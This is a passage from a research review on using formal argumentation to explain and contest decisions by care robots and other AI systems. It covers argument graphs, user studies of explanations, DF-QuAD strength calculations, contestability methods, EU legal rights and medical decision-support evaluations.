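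- The dog is alive, so the car must not hurt it. Since the car need not brake hard, it must swerve, and so must hit the tree and spare the lamp. The principle is that an animal's life is worth more than property, provided people are safe.
- The first principle outranks the second.

This is much more informative than a list of defenders. It explains why the car didn't brake and why it didn't run over the dog, but not why it chose the tree over the lamp. Another norm leads from swerving to hitting the lamp, and the manufacturer's preference for not damaging public property defeats it. LeSAC's formal explanation leaves this preference out, because it lists only norms, principles and the order of the principles. Yu and Lu mention the preference in their plain-language version and add that the designer need not explain it further. But their own requirements for a legal explanation include reasons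 for rejecting the alternatives.

They also call the explanations "very easy to be understood", without having tested them on anyone.

### When the robot does not know the facts

LeSAC treats the facts of the case as settled. Baum and colleagues designed their framework for a robot that has to act without knowing them. Their hospital robot learns that a patient wants something, but not how urgent it is, because patients who could state the urgency might always claim the highest. The robot knows only how probable each task is, from fetching water to resuscitation. It builds a graph in three layers:

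1. For each possible task, and each moral principle that applies to it, there is an argument for the actions the principle permits. Its strength is the probability of the task multiplied by the importance of the principle.
2. For each action, the robot adds up the strengths of the arguments in its favour.
3. It adds the action's expected utility for the robot's ordinary goals and chooses the action with the highest total.

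To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the robot's battery is too low to serve a request and then reach the charger. Under one principle, with an importance of 100, the robot should serve the request if it is urgent. Under another, with an importance of 5, it should recharge if the request isn't urgent. Serving the request has an expected utility of 1, and recharging has an expected utility of 4.

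| Chance that the task is urgent | Answer | Recharge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 100 + 1 = 11 | 0.90 × 5 + 4 = 8.5 | answer |
| 3% | 0.03 × 100 + 1 = 4 | 0.97 × 5 + 4 = 8.85 | recharge |

The robot's choice changes when the probability of an emergency reaches about 7.6%. If the robot leaves to recharge and the patient turns out to have needed resuscitation, the graph still correctly explains the decision, because the robot estimated a 3% chance of an emergency and weighed it as shown. The patient's family could check the sum themselves, which Baum and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. But the graph does not show why the first principle has an importance of 100 rather than 300, which would have kept the robot at the bedside.

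Baum and colleagues' method can therefore send the robot away from a patient who needs resuscitation, the same problem they objected to in maximizing expected utility. They admit that the method makes firm guarantees nearly impossible, but say that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable, even if it may not be verifiably ethical. For dangerous uses such as weapons, they would let moral principles override everything else.

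They expect people to understand the explanations, because the graph resembles the way a person weighs reasons. But they leave open how to extract a useful explanation from it. The definitions of sufficient, compact and minimal explanations don't help, because they depend on attacks between arguments and this graph has none. An explanation would need to select from the arguments, since ten unknown yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 cases, each with an argument for every principle that applies.

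### Did the graph make the decision?

All these explanations are faithful if the robot computed its decision from the graph. Deleting an argument then changes the decision exactly when the semantics implies that it should. If a speech recognizer supplied the input that the woman had refused, the explanation is faithful only to the reasoning that follows from that input, and doesn't explain how the recognizer interpreted her words.

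Designers can also fit an argument graph to decisions that another model has already made. Suppose a neural network controls the robot and has learned to offer tablets at eight o'clock whatever anyone says. A graph fitted to this morning's events might explain the offer by the mix-up with the sleeping pill. The woman would find that explanation sensible, and it matches what the robot did, but it is false. If she had meant to refuse the blood pressure tablet, the graph would imply that the robot should drop the matter, but the network would still offer the tablet. Designers can discover the error by testing such variations, but not just by reading the explanation.

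Baum and colleagues suggest that an argument graph fitted afterwards might explain opaque systems. They acknowledge that the graph may be a rationalization that doesn't reflect the true reasons, and leave the problem for later work.

People produce explanations of this kind themselves. Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, cite research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which found that people tend to decide by intuition and look for reasons afterwards if they need them. They also describe a 2019 press conference with the football manager José Mourinho, who had just joined Tottenham. A journalist asked about his earlier statement that he would never join the club because he loved the fans of its rival Chelsea too much. Mourinho replied that he had said this before Chelsea sacked him, and both he and the journalists laughed. His reply removes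 the contradiction, as a defeater should, but it is little evidence of why he took the job. A fitted graph may also sound natural because it removes a contradiction, so an explanation that people find natural isn't necessarily faithful.

### Which arguments do people choose?

A faithful explanation can still confuse people. Researchers devised definitions such as compactness to prevent this, but they had little evidence about how people explain things. Scheffers and colleagues tested these definitions on 301 adults recruited online in November 2024.

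Each participant saw eight of twenty scenarios, on subjects such as crime, environmental policy and school projects. Four had the same structure as the case against Stephen. The other four added a third counterargument, D, and another argument, H, which was the only answer to D. In this larger graph, the minimal explanation is {F, H}. Participants had to assume that A was true and tick the arguments they would use to explain A in view of the counterarguments. They gave 2,408 explanations.

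| Type of explanation | Smaller graph | Expected by chance | Larger graph | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | 51% | 32–33% | 18% | 8–16% |
| compact | 33% | 13–20% | 9% | 4–6% |
| minimal | 23% | 7–16% | 4% | 3% |

The ranges come from two ways of defining chance. One makes every set of arguments equally likely, and the other also accounts for how many arguments participants tended to choose. All the results are significantly above chance except the 18% for sufficient explanations, which does not differ significantly from the higher of its two chance figures.

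Scheffers and colleagues conclude that people prefer the types of explanation that the theory defines, though they say this needs careful interpretation. The conclusion seems too strong for the larger graph, where 82% of the explanations fitted none of the definitions, mostly because they were too short. Two-thirds contained only relevant arguments but left at least one counterargument unanswered. The average explanation had 1.74 arguments, up only slightly from 1.48 for the smaller graph, although a sufficient explanation now needed at least two. Almost a third of the participants gave a single argument every time.

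The paper suggests that mental effort may be the cause, since processing several arguments is tiring. But effort can't be the whole explanation. In the smaller graph, F answers both counterarguments and takes no more ticks to choose than E or G, yet participants chose E or G alone 385 times and F alone only 273 times. Perhaps they answered only the counterargument that seemed most serious to them.

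In an earlier experiment summarized by Scheffers and colleagues, participants preferred to explain an argument with its direct defender alone, even when an indirect one was available. Suppose someone objects that the woman named the right tablet when she refused it, but the robot knows that she was reading the name from a label. The label is then an indirect defender of the offer. Most people would presumably explain the offer by the mix-up alone, although the label is needed to answer the objection.

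These results favour giving explanations in conversation. The robot could begin with one direct defender, as most people do, and supply the others when someone asks. Scheffers and colleagues also recommend work on interactive explanations. They caution that their participants had nothing at stake, and that people might want longer explanations when the consequences are serious. Their participants also composed explanations rather than following someone else's, and a person who gives a short explanation may still want a full one from a robot that has just overruled her.

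### Does a good answer restore belief?

In Dung's theory, an argument that has been attacked and successfully defended is as acceptable as one that nobody attacked. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people agree. In one example, the first argument is that Mary doesn't limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill. The attacking argument is that Mary has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. The defending argument is that Mary is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. People's confidence in the first conclusion fell after the attack and only partly recovered after the defence.

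Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen note in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* that the experiment had only 20 participants, and they repeated it with 130. On a seven-point scale, the 103 who finished gave the argument an average rating of 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after it was attacked and defended.

One possible reason is that hearing one objection makes people think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to prevent this in two more experiments, also with 130 people each. Showing all three arguments at once made little difference to the final rating. Telling people the relevant general rules beforehand raised the ratings overall, but the defended argument's rating still didn't fully recover.

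The participants may not have been departing from the formal rules. Some singers have speech disorders, so the defence of the argument about Mary is weak. The direction of the attacks is also uncertain. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, point out that in ASPIC+, an attack on a premise like this one runs both ways unless someone ranks the arguments. An earlier study by Cramer and Guillaume found that people also usually see such attacks as mutual. If the defender and the attacker attack each other, there are two preferred extensions and only one contains the original argument, so partial confidence in that argument is reasonable.

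Whatever its cause, the effect gives designers an incentive to leave objections out of a robot's explanations. A robot that mentions an objection and answers it may convince people less than one that never mentions it, but leaving the objection out gives people less to contest.

### Do people see the same graph?

Guillaume and colleagues asked 130 students at the University of Luxembourg to draw the attacks between arguments, so that the researchers would not have to guess which attacks people had in mind. The students also marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They worked alone first, then discussed the arguments in groups of three to five, then worked alone again. The arguments concerned news reports, scientific publications and the precision of a calculation tool.

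Working alone, the students drew 64% of the attacks the theory predicted, and after discussion they drew 80%. This matters for explanation by conversation because a person who misses an attack won't ask about it.

In the simplest graph, one argument attacks another, and a third defends the attacked argument by attacking its attacker. All the usual semantics accept the defended argument, but the first answers from the 45 students who saw this graph were statistically indistinguishable from random. After discussing the graph with each other in groups, most accepted the defended argument. So people may need help to follow even a three-argument explanation.

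Another graph had two defenders that contradicted each other. In the woman's case, the nurse might say that the woman was refusing last week's sleeping pill, while her daughter might say it was a vitamin. Either account defeats the woman's refusal of the blood pressure tablet. The grounded extension is empty because each account attacks the other, but both preferred extensions include offering the tablet. Most of the 60 students who judged a graph like this accepted the defended argument and were undecided about the two defenders, as the preferred semantics implies. Rahwan and colleagues had also found that contradictory defenders restore confidence about as well as a single one does.

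Such a decision is harder to explain. When an argument is in every preferred extension, one of Borg and Bex's definitions explains it by listing its defenders from all the extensions. Here the list would include both the sleeping pill and the vitamin, which contradict each other. It wouldn't tell the woman that it doesn't matter which account is right, which is what she needs to hear.

The third graph replaced the two defenders with three, each attacking the next in a circle. Neither the grounded nor the preferred semantics accepts anything here, because none of the three can defend itself. After discussion, most of the 25 students still accepted the original argument, though the study used only one scenario of this kind. Their verdict fits a less familiar semantics called CF2, which doesn't require accepted arguments to be defended against every attack. An explanation that lists defenders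 would not justify that verdict.

Other experiments also found that people read arguments in different ways. Scheffers and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Polberg and Hunter judged the arguments in a dialogue and disagreed about how those arguments were related, partly because of what they already knew. Polberg and Hunter concluded that labels such as "accepted" and "rejected" are too crude for human judgements. Rosenfeld and Kraus asked people to choose the next argument in a conversation. An argument's acceptance under the semantics predicted their choices poorly, while its closeness to the topic and to the latest argument predicted them better.

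Hardly any of this research concerns moral decisions. The clearest exception is one of the eight sets of arguments used by Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues. Its first argument is that we should ban animal testing because animals have a right to be left unharmed. The attacking argument is that animals are too different from humans to have this right, and the defending argument is that they resemble us in their anatomy and behaviour, for example by recoiling from pain. Participants may well have already had firm opinions about animal testing, but not about Mary's phone bill. However, the study averaged the ratings for this set with those for phone bills and car batteries, so the results do not show whether people judged the moral argument differently.

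## What can a person challenge, and does the decision then change?

A person can follow a robot's explanation perfectly well and still think that the robot decided wrongly. In the blood pressure tablet example, suppose the robot has ranked preventing harm above autonomy, called the nurse, and shown the woman its argument graph. She could dispute five kinds of thing in it:

| What she disputes | What she might say | What would have to change |
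|---|---|---|
| a fact | "My doctor cancelled this tablet on Tuesday." | a premise |
| a rule | "You count a dose as missed after an hour, but I can take this one at any time today." | the rule that classifies the dose as missed |
| an attack | "I don't mind the nurse knowing, as long as nobody makes me take it." | the conflict between calling the nurse and respecting her decision |
| a priority | "In my own home, my decision matters more than a small risk." | the ranking of the duties |
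| a missing argument | "You could have asked me again after breakfast." | the list of options and the attacks between them |

Not all of these objections would stop the call. If she doesn't mind the nurse knowing, the robot still calls, but it no longer overrules her by doing so. If she disproves one fact but another justifies the call equally well, the decision should stand. A contestable system therefore has to work out what follows from each true statement, but it has to change the decision only if the remaining reasons no longer support it.

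### The case for using arguments

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that formal argumentation is the right tool for letting people contest AI decisions. Most AI systems produce an output, and sometimes an explanation, but cannot take in an objection. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ for the decision to change, offer little help to someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

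Their example is a bank's system with three rules. Anyone who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, anyone continuously employed gets a loan, and nobody else does. An applicant who took parental leave can object to the refusal itself, whatever the reason for it. She can also object to the reasoning in her case, which treated her leave as a career break. She or a regulator can also object to the whole model, because its definition of continuous employment disadvantages everyone who takes leave.

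An applicant refused by a bank can object to the refusal without an explanation, but to object to the reasoning or the model, she needs an explanation that shows the steps behind the decision. From a list of the most influential facts, she would learn that her career break counted against her, but not that the bank's definition of continuous employment was the reason.

Leofante and colleagues conclude that a contestable system needs explanations, a way for the challenger to state grounds, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress, meaning a way to correct the problem. For the loan, redress could mean adding a parental-leave exception to the first rule. Argumentation researchers already have methods for each part, including formal dialogues and procedures for revising a set of rules when new arguments arrive.

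This is a good reason to think that argumentation suits the task, but a weaker reason to think that the task needs it, as the title claims. Leofante and colleagues grant that other logical techniques, such as formal verification, could supply some of the parts. Most of the work they cite solves one part at a time, and they expect that combining the parts will take considerable engineering. They leave evidence for their claim to future work.

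### Grounds that lie outside the graph

Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists five grounds for challenging a machine that makes moral decisions:

- Ethical: the decision had bad consequences, violated a right or duty, or went against an ethical principle.
- Epistemological: the machine relied on information that was false, missing, outdated or biased.
- Explainable: the machine cannot give its reasons.
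- Empirical: the machine had the right information, but its decision did not work out as intended.
- Evaluative: people cannot give the machine feedback, intervene or override it.

A person can challenge a single decision on several grounds. In one of Aijaz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and hurts it. The owner can complain about the harm, the mistake, and the machine's inability to explain what it did.

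An argument graph can represent the ethical and epistemological grounds as attacks on rules, rankings and premises. The other three grounds concern the machine itself or what happens after it acts. Suppose the care robot reasons correctly from good information, but after its third call to the nurse the woman starts hiding her tablets in a plant pot and saying she has taken them. The policy has failed, even though nothing in the graph was false on any of those mornings. If nobody can override the robot, she cannot change that by adding an argument to its graph.

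Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important and holds that human decisions must take precedence over the machine's. The paper offers a checklist for building a complaint but does not test it on real disputes. Aijaz also acknowledges that people usually challenge a system only once it is in use, that medicine and war may leave no time for a challenge, and that a problem is harder to contest when it affects one person rather than a community. The last obstacle is serious for a woman who wants to contest the decisions of a robot in her own kitchen.

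### Rerunning the eldercare robot's decision

Liao and colleagues give their eldercare robot's scores and clauses in full, which allows a more exact test. In the original case, the patient has refused a medicine and the robot warns her that it will notify an overseer. The two calculations below apply the paper's numbers to two objections the patient might raise. The calculations do not appear in the paper.

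First, she points out that the pill is a harmless supplement. If skipping it cannot hurt her, every action should score 0 for minimizing harm. With the duties in the same order as before (commitments, readiness, harm, good, interaction, autonomy, immobility), the comparison between returning to its post to look for tasks and warning her becomes:

- seek task: (0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- warn: (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0)
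- seek task minus warn: (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0)

This difference meets clauses u3, u4 and u5. The reverse difference meets none of the ten clauses. Clause u7, which decided the original case, requires an advantage of at least one point on harm, and warning no longer has that advantage. Seeking a task also beats the other four actions, so the robot returns to its post.

The argument graph also shrinks to three of its original ten arguments: one for charging, one for seeking a task, and one that uses u4 to attack charging. Warning and notifying no longer satisfy any duty, so neither has an argument in its favour.

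Her objection is therefore sound, and the decision changes once the scores reflect it. But she has no way to make them reflect it, because none of the robot's ten perceptions concerns what the medicine is for. The decision tree would produce the same table for a vitamin as for a heart drug. The Andersons' earlier Nao prototype could have handled this case, because its overseer (though not the patient) could have entered "none" as the harm from missing the pill.

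The patient could not tell the robot about her supplement unless someone first added a perception and retrained the tree. Leofante and colleagues set aside objections to a system's inputs as trivial, since correcting an input leaves the model unchanged, but that is true only when the system has an input for the fact in question.

In the second case, the medicine is the original one, but the patient says that the warning is a serious intrusion. Its score for respecting autonomy falls from −1 to −2:

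- warn: (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −2, 0)
- seek task: (0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- warn minus seek task: (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0)

The difference still meets u7, which tolerates any loss of autonomy, so the robot still prefers warning her to leaving her alone.

Her objection makes things worse. Warning now has the same scores as notifying the overseer, so u5 is met in both directions and each action has an argument against the other in the graph. This produces two preferred extensions, one recommending the warning and the other recommending the call. The robot now has no reason to avoid the call, even though it is a greater intrusion than the one she complained about.

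Part of the problem is that the scale stops at −2, so the robot cannot record that notifying someone is more intrusive than a seriously intrusive warning. If the designers extended the scale and gave notifying a −3, the robot would rank warning first again, but that is the decision she objected to.

This patient has to dispute the clause. Raising u7's minimum for autonomy from −4 to −1 would stop it from ranking a seriously intrusive warning above seeking a task, without changing the original decision. But no clause puts seeking a task first in her case, so the robot would have no ranking between the two. She also needs a new clause for when to leave someone alone. GenEth, the program that learned the clauses, could produce one if an ethicist agreed with her and entered her case with that verdict.

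### Arguments with strengths

Her complaint that the warning was a serious intrusion lowered a score but did not affect whether u7 applied. A complaint can have a more gradual effect in weighted argument graphs, called quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks. Their arguments can support as well as attack one another. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. A rule then turns the base scores into final strengths.

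One widely used rule comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, and goes by the name DF-QuAD. It calculates an argument's strength in two steps:

1. Combine the strengths of its supporters. If these are s₁, s₂ and so on, the total support is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, or 0 if there are no supporters. Combine the attackers in the same way.
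2. Compare the totals. If they are equal, the strength is the base score. If support is greater by an amount d, the strength rises from the base score b to b + d(1 − b). If attack is greater by d, the strength falls to b − db.

Suppose the argument for calling the nurse has a base score of 0.5. The risk of a stroke supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the woman's wish for privacy attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the argument's final strength is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If she shows that the risk is smaller than the robot assumed, and the strength of that support drops to 0.4, then attack exceeds support by 0.2 and the argument's final strength becomes 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

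Whether the robot then stays silent depends on how it uses the arguments' strengths to choose an action. If it calls only when the argument for calling reaches 0.5, her objection prevents the call. If it chooses the option with the strongest argument, and the argument for doing nothing has a strength of only 0.3, it still calls, even though her objection has visibly weakened the case for calling.

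Weighted graphs can also represent weak reasons that add up, which no ranking of values could. If the argument for phoning the nurse has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.7, a single attacker of strength 0.4 gives it a final strength of 0.65. Three such attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, which lowers the argument's final strength to 0.458.

But DF-QuAD cannot represent reasons that weaken each other, like the heat and rain in Prakken's jogging example, unless the designer adds a further argument for the combination. Under this rule, adding an attacker never makes an argument stronger, so adding rain to heat cannot strengthen the case for jogging.

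DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because it avoids a fault in an earlier rule. Rago and colleagues give the example of choosing who should control the ventilation in a dining room. User control starts at 0.950, slightly ahead of the building's management system at 0.925. Someone then objects that careless users can waste energy. This lowers user control to 0.675 under the earlier rule and to 0.850 under DF-QuAD. On the figures in the example, even an objection with almost no strength would have lowered user control to about 0.725 under the earlier rule, enough to put the management system ahead.

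DF-QuAD is also related to Dung's method. If every base score is 1 and there are only attacks, it gives arguments in the grounded extension a strength of 1 and all others 0. In the three-argument graph about the tablet, the mix-up gets 1, the refusal 0, and the offer 1.

### Which change would be enough?

Someone who wants a different decision may want to know which objection could produce it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each attack and support a weight between 0 and 1, which records how relevant one argument is to another. They then treat the question as a mathematical problem, which is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength.

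In the example of the stroke risk and the woman's privacy, let w be the weight of the support and u the weight of the attack. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of the argument for calling the nurse is 0.5 + 0.5(0.8w − 0.6u). With both weights at 1, this gives 0.6. The woman can lower the strength to 0.5 by keeping u at 1 and reducing w to 0.75. The strength can only range from 0.2, when w is 0 and u is 1, to 0.9, when w is 1 and u is 0.

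Yin and colleagues prove that, in any graph without cycles, an argument has a range of possible strengths and suitable weights can produce every strength in that range. To find weights that give a chosen argument a target strength in a large graph, their program changes each weight slightly and measures the effect on that argument. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the strength closer to the target, and repeats both steps until the strength is within 0.01 of it. The measured effects also serve as an explanation because they show which connections matter most.

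Changing the weights can alter a result less than people expect. In one of the paper's examples, a film has a strength of 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. The acting and the themes support the film, and the writing counts against it. Removing the acting's support lowers the film's strength only to 0.802. The paper's figures imply that even if the user also removed the themes' support and gave the writing full weight, the strength would stay above 0.77. Most of it comes from the film's base score, which the weights cannot change, so a user who wants 0.3 has to dispute the base score.

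Yin and colleagues tested their program on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, and it always reached the target strength, usually on the first attempt. They had set each target halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so a solution always existed. The arguments had no content and the tests involved no people, so the tests show that the search works but not whether anyone would find the suggested changes reasonable.

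Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, keep the connections fixed and change the base scores. The user specifies a desired order, such as accepting a loan application above rejecting it, and which arguments' base scores may change. The best answer is the set of new base scores that produces this order with the smallest total change. In a small loan example that uses addition and subtraction, the argument for rejection initially ranks higher. Raising the base score of one intermediate argument by slightly more than 1 puts acceptance first.

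Sometimes no permitted change can alter the order of the options, so a patient could succeed in every challenge open to her without changing the decision. This happens when no chain of attacks and supports leads from the arguments she may change to the options. It also happens under DF-QuAD when two options have identical attackers and supporters and nobody may change the options' own base scores.

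Kampik and colleagues searched for solutions in random graphs with four or five layers, in which each argument affects only the next layer. The last layer held three or eight options, and the program had to put all of them in a given order:

| Base scores that could change | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| first layer only | 0–3% |
| middle layers only | 24–87% |
| all arguments | 99–100% |

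If the first layer stands for the facts of a case and the middle layers for what the system infers from them, someone allowed to dispute only the facts will rarely get the full ranking of options she wants. The comparison is loose, because these were random graphs and changing one decision is easier than reordering eight options. Some searches may also have failed even though a solution existed.

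The high success rate in the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because when every base score can change, a user can score the options in the order she wants and set everything else to 0. A system that accepted such a change would be obeying the user rather than responding to an objection. Kampik and colleagues can compute what would have to be different for a user to get the decision she wants, but she still has to show that those differences are real.

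### Correcting one case or every case

A correction can apply to one case or to the model used for every case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call these local and global contestation. They define a method as globally contestable if objecting to its reasoning in one case can improve its performance on other cases, measured by a standard chosen in advance.

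ArgEval keeps one general weighted graph for each possible decision. Each argument has a condition that states when it applies. For a new case, the system deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and uses DF-QuAD to calculate the strength of those that remain. Someone who changes an argument's base score in the general graph therefore affects every future case in which that argument applies.

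Dejl and colleagues tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They wrote 360 short patient descriptions that covered every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. With nine treatments each, this made 3,240 recommendations to check. They took the correct answers from rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed.

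To try out a correction, they picked a version of the system with middling results and looked at one patient. It rightly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, of 40 gray. But it also ranked a 60-gray dose and surgery above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that suited the patient better. They made two changes:

- In the graph for the 60-gray dose, they slightly strengthened the arguments against it and weakened those in favour, so that its strength fell just below 0.5.
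- They clarified the descriptions of two facts that the system looks for when considering surgery, because it had failed to recognize that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, is a reason not to operate.

These changes corrected the recommendations for this patient and improved the results overall:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| share of recommendations that match the correct answer | 0.8009 | 0.8784 |
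| agreement with the correct ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.9654 | 0.9775 |

About 250 more of the 3,240 recommendations now matched. The corrected version did slightly better on both measures than any other method that used the same language model.

This is good evidence that one objection can correct many cases, which the eldercare robot's graph does not allow. It is weaker evidence of how well ordinary users would do. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves, knew the correct answers, and measured the improvement on the same set of patients. A third of those patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction about the thalamus was bound to matter. The averages also don't show whether any patient's recommendation got worse. Dejl and colleagues suggest user studies as future work.

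The oncologist's rules provided a standard for judging the new recommendations better, but there is no such standard in a moral dispute over how much a patient's autonomy should count against a small risk. If the eldercare robot's designers revised u7 because one patient found its warnings intrusive, another patient might lose a warning she was glad to have.

How widely a correction should apply depends on the objection. If one woman's doctor has cancelled her tablet, the correction should apply only to her, but if the robot treats every supplement as a vital medicine, the correction should apply to everyone. If she wants to be left alone when she refuses, there is a good case for changing the priority only in her home, since her own autonomy and health are at stake. The eldercare robot cannot change the priority for one patient, because all its patients share the same ten clauses.

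### Who judges the objection?

A person who can change a system for everyone can make it worse as well as better, so it matters who may object and who decides whether an objection is sound. Leofante and colleagues found that some researchers would let the affected person object without any expert knowledge, while others would also allow objections from representatives, groups acting together as in a class action, professionals or regulators. A daughter could object on behalf of a mother who tires easily, but she may also be acting on her own wish for fewer phone calls from the robot.

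The rules of argumentation provide no way to tell whether an objection is good. The grounded extension includes every argument that no other argument attacks, so a person who can add arguments freely can defeat the robot's argument for its decision with any objection the robot can't counter, even an arbitrary one such as "Never call the nurse on a Thursday". In a weighted graph, a low base score can limit such an objection's effect, provided that the challenger doesn't set the score.

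Repetition is another weakness. Under DF-QuAD, ten attackers with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, so a relative could outweigh a strong reason by wording one weak objection in ten different ways. To prevent this, the system has to detect that all ten are the same objection, which requires comparing their meanings.

Rago and colleagues point out that DF-QuAD lets users adjust a graph until it gives the ranking they want, and warn that this is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. Leofante and colleagues cite research on identifying malicious participants in debates with several parties. But a patient who is tired of reminders may falsely say that her doctor has cancelled the tablet, without being malicious. Her objection has the same form as an honest one, so the robot needs a way to check it, such as the doctor's record.

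The robot must therefore be able to object too. Leofante and colleagues note that the literature on contestable AI rarely covers machines that challenge people. If the record still lists the tablet, the robot should say so and ask whether the doctor forgot to update it, and it should not drop its argument just because she repeats hers more forcefully.

Pressure from other people is harder to deal with. If a mother tells the robot to put safety first from now on while her son stands beside her, the robot will treat this as a valid change of priority, even if he pressured her. Checking the medical record won't help, because it doesn't show what she would have said alone. A nurse could ask her again in private before the change takes effect.

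Disputes about facts could reasonably go to whoever keeps the record, while the patient sets priorities that affect only her. A change to a clause that all patients share should go to a reviewer, who could rerun the stored cases from which GenEth learned the clauses and see which verdicts would change. When a call is urgent, the robot can phone for help first and hear the objection afterwards.

### What European law grants

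European Union law already requires some of this. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the organization responsible must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

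Leofante and colleagues cite Article 22 of the GDPR as an example of a legal requirement for contestability. It is unclear whether the article applies to a robot in a patient's home. Calling a nurse may not count as a significant effect, and if the nurse then makes the real decision, that decision is not solely automated. Article 22 also doesn't specify what counts as a sound objection, or require that a sound objection succeed.

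Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organization makes using the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not itself give her a right to contest the decision.

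Annex III includes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare services, so a program that allocates hours of home care could fall under Article 86. A robot that reminds someone to take her tablets is not on the list. If the robot were high-risk only because it was a medical device, Article 86 would not cover it, because the Act classifies medical devices under a different annex.

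Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for systems in Annex III. The postponement would therefore also affect when people can use the right in practice.

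## What has been found when clinicians and patients used argument-based systems?

Most of the evidence on whether arguments help users comes from medicine, where researchers have worked on argument-based systems since the mid-1980s. Some studies measure whether people understand an explanation or prefer it to another, while others measure whether people trust the system or make better decisions with it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another, since a doctor may like an explanation that leads her to the wrong diagnosis.

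### Three ways to justify a diagnosis

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians at two German hospitals to judge explanations for ten real cases. Each patient had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological origin. No single symptom reliably distinguishes these causes.

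The explanations did not come from an argument graph. A Bayesian network, which calculates how probable each diagnosis is from a patient's risk factors and symptoms, served as the diagnostic model. Standard tools then picked out features that mattered to its prediction, and the researchers put these into sentence templates. With invented symptoms, the three kinds of explanation look like this:

- Attribution: because the patient bit her tongue and was confused afterwards, she most likely had an epileptic seizure.
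- Counterfactual: if she had felt dizzy beforehand and recovered at once, she would most likely have had a faint.
- Exclusion: because she was lying down and did not turn pale, a faint can most likely be ruled out.

The last two kinds had a second sentence that addressed the remaining diagnosis. No template included an argument that attacked another, or a third that defended the one attacked, so the study tested how to word an argument, not how to compute which arguments to accept.

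The physicians rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and on whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. Attribution scored highest on comprehensibility and plausibility. All three scored poorly or moderately on completeness, and most of the physicians would not have used any of them with a colleague. Yet when the physicians wrote their own explanations, they often ruled out other diagnoses or listed symptoms, as the templates did. Most often, they called the case a typical example of the disease.

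In interviews, the physicians gave two main reasons for their reluctance. Nobody had told them how reliable the system was or how certain each diagnosis was. The templates were also the same for every patient, but the physicians expected difficult cases to be explained differently from simple ones.

The study measured what the physicians thought of the explanations. It could hardly have shown that the explanations improved their decisions, because the physicians gave their diagnoses before seeing any explanation, and all of them were right in eight of the ten cases.

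The method's explanations can also be unfaithful to the network. If one of the network's most influential features was not on the medical experts' list of relevant features for that diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one from the list. This makes the explanation more sensible to a doctor, but it can hide that the network relied on something irrelevant.

### Explaining surprises in intensive care

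A system called EIRA looks for intensive-care patients who respond to treatment in unexpected ways. Adrenaline should raise blood pressure, for example, so a fall after a dose is an anomaly. EIRA was good at detecting such cases but could not explain to clinicians why it had flagged them. In *Argumentation-Logic for Explaining Anomalous Patient Responses to Treatments*, Grando, Glasspool and colleagues (2011) added justifications modelled on real conversations between intensive-care clinicians.

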